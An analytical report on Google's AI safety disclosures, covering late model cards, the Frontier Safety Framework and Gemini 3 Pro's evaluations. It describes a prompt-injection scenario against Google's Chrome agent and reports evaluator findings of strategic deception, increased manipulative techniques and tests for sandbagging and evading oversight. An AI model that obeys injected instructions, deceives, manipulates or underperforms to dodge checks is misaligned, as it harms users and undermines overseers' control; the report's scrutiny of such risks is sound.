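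Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, list three relevant promises Google had made: a pledge at the White House in 2023 to publish reports, including safety evaluations, on major new models; a G7 code of conduct from the same year; and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A spokesperson told them on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that more documentation was "forthcoming". A week later, the documentation had still not appeared.

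Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave a fuller explanation. According to TIME, she said that the release was experimental and meant to collect feedback from limited use, and that a card would follow when the model was ready for full production. But Google's own round-up, *The latest AI news we announced in March*, confirms that the company had by then made the model available to all Gemini users. That is hard to reconcile with limited use, or with the 2025 edition's statement that Google opens products first to "a small portion" of users.

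Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It links to the 2025 edition for an account of the company's approach, but contains few safety results and gives those only as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the rate at which text answers broke Google's safety policies fell by 3.6 percentage points, but readers cannot tell whether it fell from, say, 4% to 0.4% or from 40% to 36.4%. The card mentions evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework but does not give their results.

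Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or might have decided to withhold results until the model reached all users. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Google called any suggestion it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Google promised a fuller report once per "model family". It added details of specific evaluations on 28 April and published a longer technical report in June.

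In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in a letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, commit to a timetable for safety reports, and name outside testers and the dates of their tests, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the model's testers included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. But it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release.

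PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* quotes two of the Seoul commitments. The first is to assess a model's risks before deploying it, which Google says it did. The quoted wording sets no deadline for publishing the results, and PauseAI alleges only that Google broke the "spirit" of this commitment. The case against Google is stronger on the second commitment, which is to explain how outside bodies such as governments take part in risk assessment, because Google did not answer journalists' direct questions about this in April and named its testers only in August.

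The word "regularly" is vague enough that none of this contradicts it. Google did publish a card, and it has published many since. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists 16 Gemini cards dated 2026. The card for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 18 November 2025, the day the model was released. But the page shows only when Google last updated each card, so readers cannot tell from it how long the first version took to appear.

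## What the February 2026 report changed, and how outsiders judge it

In the 2026 edition, Google dropped the four NIST functions and sorted its safeguards under seven headings: research, policies, testing, mitigation, launch review, monitoring and "governance forums". The steps are mostly the same as the year before, but the subject matter has changed more. Google now concentrates on agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, and on "frontier" risks, meaning severe harms that only the most capable models could cause.

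The report's best account of safeguards covers the Gemini agent in Google's Chrome browser. Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a pair of shoes, and a shop's web page contains a hidden instruction to send the user's data elsewhere. A classifier checks every page for such instructions. If it misses this one, a second safeguard restricts the agent to data related to the task. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the agent proposes and blocks any that don't fit the user's request. The agent also needs the user's confirmation before it pays for something, posts on social media or uses a password.

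Requiring an attack to get past several of these layers is sensible design, but Google does not report how often attacks succeed. Google had also begun to introduce agents in Chrome before it had finished some of its testing for agents. It had built a sandbox that imitates the web, but was still "implementing" the automated monitors that check an agent's conduct there and developing tests of long interactions that involve personal data.

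Google reports that its Content Adversarial Red Team completed "over 350" exercises in 2025. The previous edition gave "over 150" without stating a period, so the change in the yearly rate is unclear. The rate more than doubled if the earlier figure covers one year, rose by much more if it covers several years, and may hardly have changed if it covers only a few months. Google also does not define an exercise, which could mean an afternoon testing a chatbot or a month testing an agent.

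### Who approves a launch

The 2025 edition said only that executives with relevant expertise decide on launches. The 2026 report names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. Applications built on those models go through a separate system of central risk reviews and several forums.

The AGI Futures Council sits above these and is made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The council gives the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term benefits and risks of AGI. Google does not mention the council having any power to stop a release.

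This is an improvement because outsiders now know which body to ask about a particular model. But Google does not say who sits on the Launch Review forum, what evidence the forum requires, or whether it has ever refused a release.

### The pages on benefits

Four of the edition's 16 pages describe good uses of Google's AI in research on genes and algorithms, flood forecasting, and screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Google justifies this by saying that responsibility "goes beyond safeguards" and includes using AI on society's most pressing problems. That view is defensible, but it also gives a company a reason to fill a safety report with good news.

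Google first checked its eye-screening model against past cases, then ran a large study of new patients in India and Thailand. Local partners obtained clearance from regulators before using the model in clinics. It has supported nearly a million screenings, but Google does not report how many cases of the disease it missed.

Google is less careful with its flood figures. In the foreword, it credits AI with "forecasting floods for 700 million people". Eight pages later, it claims coverage of significant floods affecting "over 2 billion people across 150 countries". Both pages link to the same Google website on flood forecasting, and neither explains the difference. Richardson and King repeated the lower figure in their announcement. Google had used that figure in late 2024 for a service covering 100 countries, so the foreword is probably out of date. Both numbers count people who live where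 Google makes forecasts and don't show how many received a warning in time to act on it.

Google also describes a $7 million United Nations-led flood programme in Nigeria that can release aid based on Google's forecasts and national data. The programme's first activation, in 2025, relied on the national data.

### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

The Frontier Safety Framework got one paragraph in the 2025 edition but is central to the 2026 edition's main case study, the launch of Gemini 3. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions: 1.0 (May 2024), 2.0 (February 2025), 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026). Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro under version 3.0. The procedure below follows the latest text, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

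1. Google works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone to make a biological weapon. It defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of abilities the model would need.
2. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google runs "early warning evaluations" of those abilities. It sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level, in case a model reaches the level before the next full assessment.
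3. If a model crosses an alert threshold, Google studies how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but Google may instead raise the threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the level.
4. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring and user checks, and protects the model's weights against theft. It also writes a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
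5. An internal governance body reviews the safety case, and Google releases the model only if that body accepts the remaining risk.

Google can therefore still release a model that reaches a critical level, but it must justify the decision internally, and the framework leaves plenty of room for judgement. When Google estimates the risk a release would add, it may take into account that another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for a single decision, since a cautious release adds little danger if a less safe model is already available. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the safety standard for all of them.

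Version 3.0 added a critical level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if people could misuse its powers of persuasion to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, likely causing severe harm. Google calls this level exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage.

### Gemini 3 Pro under the framework

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) contains much of what the Responsible AI Progress Report lacks, including test results, threshold definitions and some unwelcome findings. Google concluded that the model reached none of the critical levels.

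| Risk | Main tests | Result | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Exam-style questions; red teaming by experts | Accurate answers, but too little detail or novelty to help most attackers much | Not reached |
| Cyberattacks | 12 hard challenges; 13 simulated full attacks | Solved 11 of the 12 and none of the 13 | Reached |
| Harmful manipulation | A study with 610 people | More persuasive than flashcards, but no significant gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reached |
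| Automating AI research | Five research engineering tasks | Clear gains over earlier models on two tasks | Not reached |
| Misalignment (a model working against its overseers) | 11 tests of situational awareness; 4 of stealth | Passed 3 and 1 | Exploratory, without fixed criteria |

The cyber result came closest to the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for Gemini 2.5 models. Google scored the test cautiously, counting a challenge as solved if one attempt succeeded out of at least ten and giving Gemini 3 Pro credit for two that it solved through an unintended shortcut. But a score of 11 out of 12 leaves almost no room to measure further progress, so the conclusion that the model was below the critical level depended heavily on the 13 newer simulations. Google described those results as preliminary and said little about the tasks.

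In the manipulation study, some participants discussed a topic with a chatbot that had instructions to change their minds and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured how far people's opinions moved, and whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both beat the flashcards on most measures. In separate tests, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even without an instruction to persuade anyone. Google saw no evidence that using them more often made it more effective.

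The weapons result depends heavily on where Google sets its threshold. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had crossed the alert threshold, and at first Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a laboratory biology benchmark and about the same on a virology one, yet it stayed below the threshold because version 3.0 had changed the method of assessment. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced that version, it wrote that it had sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. Google now tries to estimate how much real-world harm a model would add, rather than looking mainly at its abilities. This is closer to what matters but requires more judgement, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a threshold is better calibrated or just looser.

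Outside testers mostly agreed with Google. On chemical and biological weapons, they found that the model could save time for people with technical training but gave novices little help, and sometimes misled them. Their most worrying result was "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's own experts accepted that such behaviour could occasionally affect users, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its situation. That reasoning depends on the model's limited abilities, so it will stop applying as models improve.

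### What the summary leaves out

In the 2026 edition, Google calls Gemini 3 "our most secure model yet" and says it is less sycophantic (less prone to telling users what they want to hear), more resistant to prompt injection and better protected against misuse for cyberattacks. Google links to the framework report to explain why it "ultimately deemed it safe to deploy" the model. Read alone, the yearly report gives too favourable a picture, because it does not mention that Gemini 3 Pro crossed the cyber alert threshold, that outside testers found deception, or that the model used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor.

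Google names outside testers in the yearly report: Apollo Research (which studies deceptive behaviour in AI), the firms Vaultis and Dreadnode, and the UK AI Security Institute (which had early access). The findings are in the framework report, where Google attributes them to "third party evaluator(s)" without giving names. Google also writes in the yearly report that this scrutiny "validates" its models' adherence to the framework, but the testers examined what a model can and tends to do. Checking whether Google follows its own procedures would need something more like an audit.

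### Version 3.1 and Gemini 4

Two months after the 2026 edition, Google published version 3.1 of the framework, which introduced Tracked Capability Levels. These are lower thresholds for risks that are "significant" but not severe. One covers help with weapons that could cause significant harm, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness.

The second is only partly new. Its definition repeats, almost word for word, version 3.0's first *critical* level for misalignment, at which Google cannot rule out a model "significantly undermining human control". The same abilities now fall in the lower category, for which Google does not require a safety case. The framework also no longer includes a higher misalignment level, for models that could escape notice even when people monitor their reasoning. However, Google had never attached firm criteria to the old levels, and it now commits to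 periodic risk assessments of any model that reaches the new one, including some uses inside the company. Whether the change makes the framework stricter depends on how Google carries out those assessments.

An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the update an improvement overall, especially the tracked levels and a higher security standard for model weights. It also finds that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgement and criticises the governance section as thin. That section is a single paragraph and does not name the Launch Review forum or any other body.

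Google publishes more detail about some models than others. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on a model Google released in February 2026, complains that Google ran the framework tests but gave only a quick summary of the results. According to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google announced on 30 September that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October and gives much more detail, running to more than 90 pages. It covers the tracked levels and whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them. Google reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of the work.

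On 28 October Google introduced a newer model, Carbon. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Nearly four weeks later, Google DeepMind's index of model cards still had no entry for it. Google may have published Carbon's safety results elsewhere, but the missing entry recalls the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

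### Outside assessments

The best-known indices assess Google's wider conduct and disclosure, not the Responsible AI Progress Report itself. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of independent experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. The panel gave Google DeepMind a C- in July 2025 and a C that December, behind Anthropic and OpenAI both times. The institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the evidence for the July grade, compares what companies published about tests for biological and chemical risks. It rates the level of detail as moderate for Gemini 2.5 Pro and high for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, and finds no such tests for DeepSeek's R1. The comparison predates the Gemini 3 Pro report.

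The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about topics such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. In the December 2025 edition, the average was about 40 and Google ranked in the middle. The index measures openness, not safety, so a company could score well by publishing full details of a dangerous model. Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the whole AI field, also does not grade Google's report. Its chapter on responsible AI relies partly on other groups' measurements, including the transparency scores.

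AI Magazine (2026), a trade publication, reviewed the 2026 edition favourably. It singled out "the introduction of 'Critical Capability Levels'" as one of the report's most notable contributions, but Google had introduced them in May 2024. The mistake is understandable, since the edition describes the levels without saying when they began, but it suggests that readers can mistake older work in a yearly summary for new work.

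The 2026 edition mentions a robotics laboratory and the English school curriculum but never uses the word "copyright". This omission matters to people outside the safety field, including authors who have sued Google for using their work to train its models.

### What the law now requires

Google publishes the yearly report voluntarily, but some of its other safety documents are now required by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and outside evaluators' role in it. If the law had applied in March 2025, Google probably could not have waited 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro to publish its model card, unless it had persuaded the state that the release was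 mainly for evaluation, which the law exempts.

Google has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their riskiest models, and publish summaries where needed to manage the risks. They also commit to having a policy for complying with copyright law. Separately, the EU's AI Act requires a public summary of the content used in training. Google's yearly report contains almost no information about that content.

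### The responsibility team's move

Helen King, who co-signed the post announcing the 2026 edition, leads DeepMind's responsibility team. In August 2026, Google was planning to move that team into its global affairs organisation.

The plan reverses Pichai's 2024 decision. It moves the team away from the people who build the models and gives it some independence from them. But the team will now belong to the part of the company that deals with governments, and that part has an interest in how Google's safety record looks. Much depends on whether King's team has a say in DeepMind's Launch Review forum.
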